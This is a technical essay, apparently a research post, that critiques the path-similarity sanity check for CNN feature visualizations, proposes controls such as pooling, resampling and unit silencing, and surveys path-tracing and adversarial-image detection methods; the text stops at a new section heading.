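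A rough model shows why this matters. (The model is an argument, not a finding, and correlations don't really add up this neatly.) Suppose photographs of different classes correlate at p simply because both are photographs, with an object, a background and some smooth areas, and that sharing a class adds c. Then s_diff = p and s_same = p + c. For a visualization and a photograph, write p′ for the general part and c′ for the class part. The normalized score becomes

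(p′ + c′ − p) / c.

Let p = 0.30 and c = 0.10. A visualization with p′ = 0.30 and c′ = 0 gets a score of 0. It has nothing of its class, which is how one would normally interpret a 0. But a visualization with p′ = 0.20 and c′ = 0.10 also gets a 0, even though it produces everything specific to crocodiles, on top of an overall pattern unlike a photograph's. Someone trying to learn what the "crocodile" unit responds to would want to know which of these they had.

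Pairing photographs with visualizations of a different class would distinguish the two visualizations. A photograph of a crocodile and a visualization of "pizza" share the general part p′ but not the class part c′, so subtracting their correlation from s_vis leaves c′. This difference would be 0 for the first visualization and 0.10 for the second. The control would need no new images, because Geirhos and colleagues already had ten visualizations for each of ten classes. Their published comparisons don't include it, and it seems to me the most useful control still missing.

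There is indirect evidence that all visualizations share such a shift. Görgün and colleagues took photographs and visualizations of five dog breeds and used t-SNE to plot their activations in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 in two dimensions. The photographs formed five clusters, one per breed. The standard Fourier visualizations all landed on a single spot away from every photograph. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the spot's distance from the photographs is not very informative, but the visualizations of different breeds evidently had more in common with each other than with photographs of their own breeds.

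Sketches would make another good control. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of 50,889 images with about 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. One could pair a sketch of a crocodile with a photograph of a crocodile, which, like s_vis, would compare images from two different collections. NINCO can't provide such pairs because it shares no classes with ImageNet. If sketches and photographs of the same class correlated well above s_vis, an unfamiliar style would not be enough to explain the low scores. If their correlation were as low as s_vis, distribution shift would become a much more plausible explanation.

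### Features in different places

The original test compares activations position by position, so it lowers the score when the same feature appears in different places. For example, a channel with four positions that responds to eyes might have activations (0, 9, 0, 0) for an image with an eye at the second position and (0, 0, 9, 0) for an image with an eye at the third. Their Pearson and Spearman correlations are both −0.33, although the channel responded equally strongly to the eye in each image. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a region, reduces both maps to 9, so they match.

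If two maps of n positions each contain a single nonzero response, at different positions, the correlation between them is −1/(n − 1). This is practically zero for a map of 112 by 112, so in larger maps a mismatch lowers the score because a positive correlation is missing, not because the correlation is substantially negative.

Mismatches in position also lower the same-class baseline, so they can explain a low normalized score only if they lower scores for visualizations more than for photographs. They might do so because people tend to center the subject of a photograph, which gives photographs some agreement in position that visualizations lack. Another possible reason is that standard visualizations often repeat the same motif across the image, which Görgün and colleagues describe as a large number of high activations in one channel.

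A made-up layer illustrates the effect repetition can have. The layer has two channels with four positions each. One channel responds to eyes and the other to plain background.

| Image | Eye channel | Background channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph 1 | 0, 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 9, 9 |
| Photograph 2 | 0, 0, 9, 0 | 9, 9, 0, 9 |
| Visualization | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The two photographs correlate at 0, and the visualization correlates with each of them at −0.5, so repetition lowers the visualization's correlation beyond the ordinary mismatch between photographs. This happens because the repetition fills the space where the background should be, which is a real difference in what the network receives. After max pooling, each photograph becomes (9, 9) and the visualization becomes (9, 0), so the eyes match but the background is still missing.

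The comparison depends on how each channel is pooled. Averaging each channel gives the photographs 2.25 in the eye channel and the visualization 9, so repetition still affects the result. Görgün and colleagues use a third option when they build their own visualizations: they sort the values within each channel before comparing them. Sorting removes the positions of the responses but keeps their number, so (0, 9, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 9, 0) both become (0, 0, 0, 9), while (9, 9, 9, 9) stays different.

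Repeating the sanity check with maxima, averages and sorted values would separate the possibilities fairly well. If scores rose with all three, position was the main problem. If they rose only with maxima, the visualizations activate the right channels but too often. If they stayed near 0 with all three, the visualizations use different channels, and the original conclusion would be much stronger.

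Nobody appears to have averaged each channel's activations over height and width before comparing optimized visualizations with natural images, though the computation is simple and researchers do similar things for other purposes. *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations* (2024), a paper about networks that generate images, pools activations this way before comparing two synthetic images. Pooling would make the comparison much faster, since it would shrink the largest layer from 802,816 values to 64. In the last convolutional stage, pooled averages are arguably the fairer measure, because Inception-V1 averages each channel there before computing class scores, so the position of a response in that stage can't affect those scores.

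### Small gaps between the baselines

Poor agreement in position also lowers the same-class baseline towards the different-class baseline, and the smaller gap magnifies errors. An error of 0.01 in s_vis moves the normalized score by 0.1 if the baselines are 0.30 and 0.40, but by 0.5 if they are 0.30 and 0.32, as in the earlier example. At the smallest gap that Geirhos and colleagues allowed, the same error would move the score by 1.

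The baselines contain errors too. Write z for the normalized score and g for the gap. For small errors,

change in z ≈ [error in s_vis − z × (error in s_same) − (1 − z) × (error in s_diff)] / g.

When z is near 0, an error in the different-class baseline, s_diff, matters as much as an error in s_vis, while an error in the same-class baseline hardly matters. Low scores therefore depend heavily on a good estimate of s_diff.

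Errors of this kind should raise scores about as often as they lower them, producing a ragged curve with values above and below the true scores. It would take some luck for such errors to keep the curve near 0 for two thirds of the network, but less than if the errors in each layer were independent. Every layer uses the same ten classes and visualizations, so an unlucky choice of classes could shift many neighbouring layers in the same direction. Smoothing over seven layers would also hide some of the raggedness.

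Looking at differences instead of ratios would help. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which introduces a method for exaggerating features in a photograph, subtracts the correlation between natural images from the correlation under test in each layer. According to the paper, correlations vary a lot between neighbouring layers of different types, and a plot of the differences needs no smoothing. Readers can also use the raw correlations that Geirhos and colleagues plotted to see roughly where the gap is small.

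The other check is to resample whole classes by drawing ten at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recomputing all three averages, perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the resulting curves would show how much the result depends on the particular classes, which the published band of standard deviations doesn't show. With only ten classes, this would still be approximate, and using more classes would be better.

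### Differences that don't affect the target

A visualization might also differ from photographs in ways that don't affect the unit, such as having unusual edges and textures. But those edges and textures don't obviously explain the low scores in the middle layers.

Harmless differences are not always low-level, though. The toy unit T = A + B shows this if the layer below it also contains a third unit, C, with no connection to T. A photograph gives A, B and C activations of 4, 0.2 and 0, and a visualization gives them activations of 4, 0.2 and 9. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of activations is −0.5, yet T responds with 4.2 to both images, through the same units and in the same proportions. A comparison of whole layers can't distinguish C from a unit that affects T.

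More generally, let Δa be the difference between two sets of activations in one layer, and let g be the gradient of the target with respect to that layer. For small differences, the target changes by about g · Δa. A difference at right angles to g has almost no effect, however large it looks in a correlation. (The differences between visualizations and photographs are not small, so this only illustrates the idea.)

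In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) point out that two networks can have similar activations and still differ in which small changes to an image they can distinguish. They propose measuring that sensitivity directly. They don't test visualizations, but their work is a reminder that activations can be similar even if later computation depends on different things, and the reverse can also happen. For visualizations, the control is to weight each unit by its contribution to the target, which the original test doesn't do.

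### Very strong activations

The unusual strength of the activations could itself cause a low score, but not through scale alone, because doubling every activation in a layer would leave all three similarity measures unchanged.

Because of the ReLU, very strong inputs can activate units that photographs don't. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(a − 5) outputs 0 when its input a is 4, and 4 when a is 9. Geirhos and colleagues used this to tamper with a ResNet-50. They added units with a bias so negative that visualizations activated them but no photograph did. All 512 channels in one layer then produced nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy on photographs didn't change.

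This shows that strength can cause separate paths in a network built for that purpose, but not that it does so in ordinary networks. If it did, the mismatch should be worst where the visualization's activations exceed normal levels the most. Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits the excess in the first layers, so the mismatch would probably grow with depth. But the published scores are lowest in the early and middle layers and higher at the end. That counts somewhat against strength as the main cause, though this is only a guess without measurements of the excess in each layer.

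A direct control would be to stop the optimization when the class score reaches the level of a typical photograph, and to measure path similarity for that image as well as for the final one. If path similarity were equally low for both, the final image's higher class score would not be the cause. Geirhos and colleagues show example images after 1, 8, 32, 128 and 512 steps, but they report path similarity only for finished visualizations.

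Adversarially trained networks, whose training includes images altered to mislead them, could also help test whether differences in activation strength lower the score. Geirhos and colleagues found that visualizations and photographs produced closer ranges of activation in one such ResNet-50. For some units, a few photographs produced slightly higher activations than the visualization. The researchers used this network only to check that their tampering still worked, so its path similarity remains unknown. A high score would be suggestive but hard to interpret, because adversarial training changes much more than activation strength.

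### Shared backgrounds

Photographs of one class often have similar backgrounds. Crocodiles are usually near water, so two photographs of crocodiles may correlate partly because of the water. A visualization that shows scales and teeth but no water would then score below the same-class baseline just because the water is missing.

Networks carry background information. *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (2024) reports that images of the same category share their main pathways in shallow layers, and that one of the shared channels in the third layer corresponds to backgrounds. Görgün and colleagues show a channel in ResNet-50 that responds strongly to the background of an animal photograph but has little relevance to the later unit they study, an ear detector.

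The effect of shared backgrounds depends on the score. Suppose the same-class baseline is 0.40, with 0.06 of it coming from shared water, and the other baseline is 0.30. If s_vis is 0.33, the score is 0.3. Removing the water without changing anything else would lower the same-class baseline to 0.34 and raise the score to 0.75. But if s_vis is 0.30, the score is 0 with or without the water. An inflated same-class baseline can therefore make a mediocre visualization look bad, but it can't turn a decent score into 0. Since the published scores stay close to 0 in most layers, shared backgrounds within a class can't be the main explanation for them.

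Backgrounds shared by many classes are a more serious concern. Photographs of cats and airplanes may both include blue sky, which raises the different-class baseline. A visualization with no sky lacks this similarity, so its score can drop to 0 or below even if its class-specific features are right. In the notation above, its p′ is lower than p. Comparing it with visualizations of the wrong class would correct for this.

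One could also cut the object out of each photograph and paste it onto different backgrounds, then recompute all three correlations. The pasted images would be a little unnatural, so it would be sensible to include some with backgrounds typical of their class. Geirhos and colleagues didn't vary the backgrounds, and no one else seems to have done so for this test.

### Choosing photographs for a hidden unit

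Without labels to go by, any choice of photographs for a hidden unit already contains an assumption about what the unit responds to.

Researchers usually choose comparison images that strongly activate the unit. Görgün and colleagues cut training images into patches, resize them, average the unit's activation over each patch, and keep the patches with the highest averages. They take no more than one patch from each image. Otherwise a single photograph with a lot of grass might supply half of the set, and the same-class baseline would mostly measure the similarity between patches of that photograph.

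Patches also add less noise to the comparison than whole photographs, because a hidden unit typically responds to only a small part of an image. Centring each patch where the unit responds also puts the relevant feature in roughly the same position every time, which removes much of the position problem. For a fair comparison, the visualization should then maximize the unit's response at one central position, because maximizing the average over the whole map encourages repeated motifs that no patch will match.

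The patches with the highest activations are themselves extreme. They show what the unit responds to most strongly, but the question is usually how it responds to ordinary photographs. *Feature Accentuation* suggests how unrepresentative the very top can be. For each of 50 units in a middle layer of Inception-V1, the researchers took the crop with the highest activation. They then looked for responses that this crop might not explain by searching the 1,000 highest of about 2.45 million recorded activations (the top 0.04 percent) for the crop least similar to it across all the channels in that layer.

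A better set would cover the whole range of activations. One could sort all patches that activate the unit and draw equal numbers from, say, the top 0.1 percent, the next 1 percent, the next 10 percent and the rest. Each band needs its own same-class baseline and s_vis. If path similarity is high in the top band and falls to 0 below it, the visualization describes little beyond the unit's strongest responses. The lower bands will probably be more mixed and have smaller gaps between the baselines, so they need more patches for an equally reliable score.

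Random patches are a weak choice for the different-class baseline, because almost any patch with fur in it will resemble a cat's ear more than it resembles a random piece of sky or wall. A stricter choice comes from the same experiment in *Feature Accentuation*, which found, for each target crop, the most similar crop on which the unit's activation was exactly 0. These near misses share most of the surroundings but lack whatever the unit responds to. If a visualization is closer to the activating patches than to the near misses, it has probably captured something specific.

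Some hidden units respond to several unrelated things, like the unit in Inception-V1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Putting all of these into one comparison set gives misleading results. Suppose patches within each group correlate at 0.40, while patches from different groups correlate at only 0.30, the same as unrelated patches. If the visualization shows a cat's face and the network processes it like a natural one, it should correlate at about 0.40 with the cat faces but only about 0.30 with the cat legs and cars, which lowers its average score.

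| Comparison patches | s_diff | s_same | s_vis | Normalized score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat faces | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.7 |
| Cat legs | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fronts of cars | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| All three, in equal numbers | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.323 | 0.7 |

The visualization matches one group and is unrelated to the other two, yet the combined set gives a score of 0.7, which suggests a good result for the unit as a whole. The score is high because mixing the groups lowers the same-class baseline along with s_vis. Mixing also shrinks the gap to 0.033, so an error of 0.01 moves the score by 0.3.

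The groups should therefore have separate baselines and, ideally, separate visualizations. Researchers can form the groups by hand or by clustering the patches according to their activations in an earlier layer. Because clustering puts patches with similar activations together, it raises the same-class baseline in that layer and makes the visualization look worse than it should. Using half of the patches to define the clusters and the other half to measure the baselines doesn't fully solve this, because the new patches still join whichever cluster they resemble most. Grouping the patches by what people see in them avoids the problem, but assumes that the network divides them up in the same way.

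## Tracing which units contribute to the response

Even with better comparison photographs, path similarity still measures how active the earlier units are. A very active unit, like unit C in the earlier toy network, may have no effect on the target, and a barely active one may have a large effect. To find out which units produce a response, a researcher has to measure how much each one contributes.

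Contributions are easy to calculate in the layer directly below the target. A unit with activation a and weight w adds w × a to the target's sum, and these contributions add up to the response, excluding the bias. Two made-up layers show how much activations and contributions can differ.

### Two layers of four units

In this layer, two of the four units have no connection to the target:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Response |
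| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Activation, photograph | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | |
| Activation, visualization | 0 | 4 | 3 | 9 | |
| Contribution, photograph | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Contribution, visualization | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The Spearman correlation between the two sets of activations is −0.8, which is very low. But the activations differ only in units 1 and 4, which have no effect on the target, so the contributions to its response are identical.

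Now give the target different weights and change the activations:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | |
| Activation, photograph | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | |
| Activation, visualization | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | |
| Contribution, photograph | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Contribution, visualization | 5 | 4 | 3 | 20 | 32 |

Here the Spearman correlation is 1.0, because unit 4 is the weakest in both cases. Pearson's correlation and cosine similarity are both about 0.96. Yet a unit that is inactive on the photograph contributes 20 of the visualization's total response of 32.

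The test on Inception-V1 could miss units like this one. In layers where the scores are high, a few units with large weights could supply most of a visualization's response without noticeably changing a correlation computed over thousands of values.

Each class score in Inception-V1 is a weighted sum of channel averages, so a channel's exact contribution at the last step is its average multiplied by its weight. Units in earlier layers affect the score through many later units, some of which are at zero for a given image. No single way of dividing the response among these earlier units is clearly correct, and researchers have tried several.

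### Gates, effective paths and datapaths

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, attach a gate to each channel, meaning a number that multiplies the channel's output. They keep the network's weights fixed and, for one image x, adjust the gates g by gradient descent to minimize

D(f(x), f(x; g)) + γ Σ g_k, with every g_k ≥ 0.

Here f(x) is the original prediction, f(x; g) is the prediction with the gates in place, and D measures the difference between them. A larger γ favors smaller gates. Channels that the prediction doesn't depend on end up with gates at or near 0, and the remaining channels form the critical data routing path.

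Researchers compare two images by comparing their lists of gates. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) reports that each list contains 1,152 numbers for AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, and 15,104 for ResNet-50. It also reports that the gates range from 0 to 10, so the procedure can amplify a channel as well as weaken it.

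Qiu and colleagues avoid this fitting. Their "effective path" comes from working backwards through the network:

1. Start with the unit for the predicted class.
2. Multiply each of its inputs by the corresponding weight, and sort the products from largest to smallest.
3. Keep the fewest inputs that together supply at least a fraction θ of the unit's sum. The default is half.
4. Treat every unit kept in step 3 as a new starting point, and repeat back to the first layer.

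In the layer with weights (0, 2, 1, 0), this keeps, for both images, only unit 2, which supplies 8 of the 11. With weights (1, 1, 1, 10), it keeps only unit 4 for the visualization, but for the photograph it keeps units 1 and 2, which supply 9 of the 12. The paths therefore overlap completely in the first case, where the Spearman correlation was −0.8, and not at all in the second, where it was 1.0.

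Qiu and colleagues measure the overlap between two paths with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of connections the paths share divided by the number that appear in either. They also merge the paths of all correctly classified training images of a class into one class path, and calculate what fraction of the connections in a new image's path are also in the class path. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the class paths of two digits have an average Jaccard coefficient of about 0.5. The average is about 0.35 between "1" and the other digits, and the coefficient reaches 0.6 for "5" and "8", which look more alike.

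This method can also handle features that appear in different places. A convolutional layer reuses the same weights at every position, so an ear on the left and an ear on the right use the same weights. One can therefore count the weights on a path instead of the individual connections. Qiu and colleagues detected adversarial images on AlexNet about equally well with either count.

The effective path leaves out inhibition, because negative products never help to reach the threshold. Suppose a photograph gives a target +10 from one unit and −6 from another, for a total of 4, while a visualization gives it +10 and 0, for a total of 10. Both effective paths contain only the first unit, even though the visualization's response is higher because the second unit doesn't inhibit the target. Studies that use the method on visualizations need to record negative contributions separately to capture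 this difference.

In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) show why tracing a path through highly active units works poorly in real networks too. They gave ResNet-101, a 101-layer network, a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog. The most active channel they found detects balls, and the next most active detects dogs' heads. The ball is easy to see in the photograph but does little to identify the breed.

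Their alternative, datapath extraction, looks for the smallest set of channels that preserves the prediction. Trying every set would take far too long, so they handle one layer at a time and let each channel j belong to the path to a degree z_j between 0 and 1. They then estimate how much the prediction p would change if the channels were weakened to that degree:

p(x) − p(x; z) ≈ Σ (1 − z_j) a_j · ∂p/∂a_j.

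Here, a_j is the channel's activation map, and the gradient ∂p/∂a_j measures how small changes to that map affect p. The method computes the gradients only once, and choosing the z_j is then a comparatively easy optimization problem. Liu and colleagues compare paths using the cosine similarity of activations or the Jaccard coefficient of the selected channels.

For the sheepdog, the top five channels no longer include the ball detector. Most of them detect ears, heads and similar features. The one exception responds to white stripes with dark borders, which puzzled the researchers until they noticed the white strip between a sheepdog's eyes. The result is encouraging, but the formula is only accurate for small changes, and removing a channel altogether is a large one. (Görgün and colleagues use a related idea, weighting channels by their relevance, inside their visualization method.)

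Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) return to learned gates for accuracy in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a follow-up to the paper of the same title. They also describe a problem that affects any search for a smallest path. If two channels detect the same thing, the path can use either one. In a six-layer network, they extracted two almost equally good paths for the same photograph of a deer, each with a different channel that detected deer heads. If one image can have two different paths, comparing the paths of two images can easily overstate how differently the network processes them.

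Their remedy is to penalize differences between paths, so that the search selects shared channels when several choices work equally well. For visualizations, the penalty would have to apply equally to every pair, including pairs of photographs, or it would raise s_vis without raising the baselines.

Cost is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Qiu and colleagues give these average times per image:

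| Method | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned gates | 106.4 seconds | 406.3 seconds |
| Effective path, whole network | 1.43 seconds | 68.3 seconds |
| Effective path, last few layers | 0.43 seconds | 0.83 seconds |

At these speeds, computing effective paths for 500 photographs and 100 visualizations would take about 11 hours on ResNet-50, and computing learned gates would take nearly three days. Cao and colleagues' datapath extraction usually takes a few minutes. Tracing contributions to a selected group of neurons takes them about 5 seconds, or under 1 second with the older approximation.

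Effective paths seem the most practical choice for visualizations, as long as inhibition is recorded too. The procedure could start from a hidden unit as easily as from a class unit, and it doesn't alter the network while measuring it.

### The paths of adversarial images

Researchers have mostly used these methods on adversarial images, and nobody appears to have used them to compare standard feature visualizations with photographs. Adversarial images are relevant because an attack also optimizes pixels, though it starts from a photograph. The source class is the photograph's class, and the target class is the class the network assigns after the attack.

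Liu and colleagues followed 11 photographs of pandas and their adversarial versions through ResNet-101, which classified all 11 adversarial versions as guenon monkeys. (On 1,000 images, the same attack reduced the network's accuracy from 96.3 percent to 0.9 percent.) In the early layers, the activations of each photograph and its adversarial version had a similarity of almost 1. The similarity dropped sharply at one later layer and then continued down to 0. At the layer with the sharp drop, the channel with the largest difference detects black patches that look like a panda's ear.

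Cao and colleagues reexamined one of these pandas by tracing contributions. They followed the missing ear back to an earlier channel that detects boundaries between black and white. They also found that the adversarial panda's path joined that of a monkey photograph near the end of the network. A channel there that detects monkeys responded to the top right corner of the panda picture, where a dark strip between two lighter patches looks a little like a monkey's nose and cheeks. A channel in an earlier layer that detects animals' eyes responded to the same corner.

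So the network classified the adversarial panda as "monkey" at least partly through channels that photographs of real monkeys activate. But this is only one image, and an expert chose it and interpreted the channels by eye. Of the ten photographs, the monkey photograph was also the one whose path most resembled the panda's.

A larger experiment in the same paper suggests that such a clear pattern is uncommon. Cao and colleagues attacked ten images from each of 100 classes. They counted a case only if the adversarial path moved away from the source path, relative to the target path, at each of the last eight layers. When they compared each adversarial image with the most similar target photograph, 4.2 percent of cases passed with their method and 1.1 percent with the learned gates of Wang and colleagues. If each layer were a coin flip, at most about 0.4 percent would pass. The pattern is therefore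 more common than expected by chance, but most adversarial images don't meet this strict criterion.

Qiu and colleagues seem to conclude instead that attacks work through normally inactive paths. An adversarial image has a smaller fraction of its connections inside the class path of its predicted class than an ordinary photograph typically does. The drop is largest at the boundary between the convolutional and fully connected layers in AlexNet, and in the last several layers in ResNet-50. The different attacks produce nearly the same pattern on AlexNet.

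The two findings are compatible because an adversarial panda image can activate the usual monkey detector through connections that monkey photographs rarely use. The same could be true of an optimized visualization. The final detector's label would then be right, but the picture would still be a poor guide to what normally activates it.

Qiu and colleagues also traced paths back from the network's second choice of class. Adversarial images overlap with that class's path more than ordinary photographs do, because the second choice is often the source class. Combining the overlaps for the first and second choices in a simple weighted sum gave these detection results:

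| Network | Images to detect | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | Small perturbations | 0.92–0.95 |
| AlexNet | Small perturbations | 0.85–0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | Small perturbations | 0.88–0.89 |
| AlexNet | Small perturbations towards a chosen class | 0.94 |
| AlexNet | Adversarial patch at half the image's scale | 0.90 |
| AlexNet | Unrecognizable random images | 0.91 |

The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One attack that repeatedly adjusts all the pixels of ImageNet photographs was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.82.

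These numbers show that path overlap helps distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones, but doesn't separate them cleanly. In *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reran the effective-path detector on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and got values from 0.73 to 0.99 depending on the network and the attack.

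*Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (2024) offers a less clear result. It traces how each pixel spreads through the channels of VGG-16, a 16-layer network, and records the fraction of the image that has strong pathways through each of 5,696 channels. The distance between two images' lists of fractions measures how different their pathways are. The comparison covers 400 groups, each with an original photograph, its adversarial version and a photograph from the target class.

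Surprisingly, the adversarial images were farther from the target photographs than the unmodified originals were. The paper also reports that adversarial pathways gradually approach those of the target, and illustrates this with an image of a deer that the network misclassifies as an airplane. Both can be true, because the total distance includes every layer and the pathways may get closer only in the later ones.

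More fundamentally, the pathways this method traces can't be read as contributions to the response, because it adds 1 to every weight before tracing. A weight of −0.3, which inhibits the next unit, becomes +0.7. The paper also reports no detection rate, so its result can't be compared directly with those of Qiu and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues.

### From a perturbed photograph to an image made from noise

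A slightly altered photograph of a panda, made by an adversarial attack, still has the panda's edges, colours and fur, so the early layers process it almost as they processed the original. The attack only has to change activations in later layers enough to change the classification. An optimization that starts from noise has none of this content. It also continues well after the network assigns the image to the target class, and may reach a higher score than any photograph does.

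Adversarial images and optimized visualizations therefore tend to differ from natural images in different layers. Qiu and colleagues found that the last three layers of AlexNet were enough to detect every kind of adversarial image about as well as the whole network did, while random images needed one more layer. In ResNet-50, the last ten layers were enough for all of these images. In Inception-V1, visualizations had low path similarity with natural images in the first two thirds of the network, where studies of small perturbations provide the least evidence.

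Adversarial patches are closer to visualizations. They are conspicuous pictures that make a network misclassify almost any photograph containing them, and they still work when shifted, rotated or rescaled. Standard visualizations have to withstand much the same changes while they are being optimized. In AlexNet, larger patches were easier to detect. This fits the idea that paths become less like those of natural images as more of the image comes from optimization, although larger patches also cover more of the photograph.

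Fooling images are even more similar to optimized visualizations. They start as meaningless images and evolve by trial and error until a network assigns them to some class with high confidence. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a detector could distinguish them from ordinary images using a few units along paths through the network.

Each path has exactly one unit per layer. The search starts from random units, changes one at a time, and keeps a change if the path gets better at separating normal images from abnormal ones. For each class, 21 such paths vote on a new image. The paths used for fooling images came from a search whose abnormal images were photographs from an unrelated collection, so the search could not adapt to fooling images in particular.

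On five networks trained on digits or small photographs, the path detector's AUC for fooling images was between 0.996 and 1.000. A detector that used only the network's confidence caught none of the fooling images when it was set to accept 95 percent of normal images. So images can produce confident, ordinary-looking outputs while their internal activations are clearly abnormal. For adversarial images, the path detector's AUC ranged from 0.91 to almost 1.00.

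This is the best evidence here that images optimized without a starting photograph produce unusual activations in networks that nobody has tampered with. It also suggests that misplaced features are not the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues average each convolutional channel over all positions before using it.

But the result doesn't show that the networks recognize these images through different units. The detector needs only a small, reliable difference, and the search selects units that reveal it, whether or not they contribute to the class score. In some of the networks, the best of the random starting paths detected plain noise about as well as the final paths did. This suggests the abnormality was spread widely, including over units that may not matter to the prediction.

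### Silencing the units that photographs use

Researchers could identify the units that the target's response to photographs depends on, silence them, and test whether the visualization still activates the target. This experiment could do more to settle the question than any of these comparisons.

In the earlier toy network, T = A + B, the photograph gave A = 4 and B = 0.2, while the visualization gave A = 0.5 and B = 9. Silencing A reduces the response to the photograph from 4.2 to 0.2, leaving about 5 percent of it, but reduces the response to the visualization only from 9.5 to 9, leaving about 95 percent. If both responses had relied mainly on A, both would have fallen sharply.

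In a real network, the test could go as follows:

1. Divide the photographs that activate the target into two halves.
2. With the first half, find the units in one layer that contribute most to the response. Take enough of them to account for, say, 80 percent.
3. Replace their activations with their averages over unrelated photographs.
4. Measure how much of the response remains for the second half of the photographs and for several visualizations.
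5. Repeat with the same number of randomly chosen units that are about equally active.

The second half of the photographs provides a fair baseline, because even two photographs of cats don't depend on exactly the same units. In step 3, replacing the units' activations with their averages is usually safer than setting them to zero. If a unit has an activation of around 5 on nearly every photograph, later layers may depend on it, and changing it to 0 could disrupt them in ways unrelated to cats. Silencing random units in step 5 shows how much damage comes from silencing that many units, whichever they are.

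The reverse test restricts units that photographs barely activate. One version caps every unit in a layer at the highest activation it reaches on a large set of photographs. In the layer with weights (1, 1, 1, 10), this caps unit 4 at 0, and the response to the visualization falls from 32 to 12, the same as the response to the photograph. The caps don't affect how the network processes any photograph in the set. This version would detect unusually strong activations but not unusual combinations of normal ones.

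Qiu and colleagues report that accuracy drops as soon as they begin to deactivate parts of the effective path, which supports the claim that the units on that path matter for ordinary images. They don't report how deactivating them affects the network's response to optimized images.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) come closer in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*. They pick one unit, score the filter weights that lead to it by their importance to its response, and remove the unimportant ones. The smaller circuit that remains still computes roughly the same response. They compare three scoring methods and also extract even smaller circuits that preserve the unit's response to particular images.

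Those smaller circuits could be used for this test with little change. One could extract a circuit that preserves a unit's responses to photographs, check it on held-out photographs, and then show it the unit's visualization. If the held-out photographs still activated the unit but the visualization no longer did, the response to the visualization must have depended on connections that are unnecessary for responding to the photographs. No one seems to have published this comparison with both the held-out photographs and the random control.

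The test could be checked on a ResNet-50 to which Geirhos and colleagues added units that only visualizations activate. Removing those units should change the effect of a visualization but not of any photograph. If the test misses this separate path, it can't rule one out in an ordinary network.

### Dormant pathways

Silencing units creates activations that no image would normally produce, and the rest of the network may react in unexpected ways. Suppose the toy target has a third input, so that T = A + B + D, and D = ReLU(4 − 10A). D is zero whenever A is at least 0.4, as it is for both the photograph and the visualization. Silencing A raises D to 4. The response to the photograph is then 0 + 0.2 + 4 = 4.2, the same as before.

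The researcher would wrongly conclude that A had no role in the response, when A supplied nearly all of it and D took over only because A was silenced. The researcher can catch this error by recording every later unit before silencing A, then repeating the experiment with the units that were silent in that recording held at zero. D can then no longer respond, and T falls to 0.2, as it should.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a subtler version in language models. In a common experiment, researchers copy part of a network's activations from one input to another. If the output changes accordingly, they often infer that the copied part normally carries the relevant information. This inference can fail when the copied part is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of several units, as it often is.

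A toy network like theirs has one input x and three hidden units, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x. The output is 2 × h2 + h3, which equals x. All of the information reaches the output through h3, because the output doesn't depend on h1, and h2 could affect the output but is always 0.

We can run the network on x = 1 and copy in the activations from x = 5, but only along the direction that mixes h1 and h2 equally. The activation along this direction differs between the two inputs because h1 differs. Copying it adds 2 to both h1 and h2, so the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The result appears to show where the network carries x, though neither h1 nor h2 contributes to the output when the network runs normally.

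Silencing whole units doesn't mix them in this way, so it avoids this particular error. Learned gates and pruning need more care because they search for any altered network that preserves the response. Removing an inhibiting unit or amplifying a weak one can produce the response through units that didn't contribute to it before. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that small paths found by pruning don't necessarily contain the information that mattered in the original image. They recommend selecting units by their contribution in the intact network instead.

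Unit 4 in the layer with weights (1, 1, 1, 10) is the same kind of dormant pathway, but the visualization activates it without any change to the network. A causal test of visualizations has to distinguish dormant units that the visualization activates from those that only the intervention activates. Researchers can do this by recording all activations for both natural images and visualizations in the intact network before silencing any units.

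## Making visualizations that follow natural paths, and testing them

Low path similarity could be an unavoidable result of optimizing an image, or it could come from the standard method, which starts from noise and ignores every layer except the target's. Tagade and Rumbelow's prototypes suggest that the method is the cause, but they changed several parts of it at once. *Feature Accentuation* gives clearer evidence because it varies only one number and measures how the path changes.

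### Starting from a photograph

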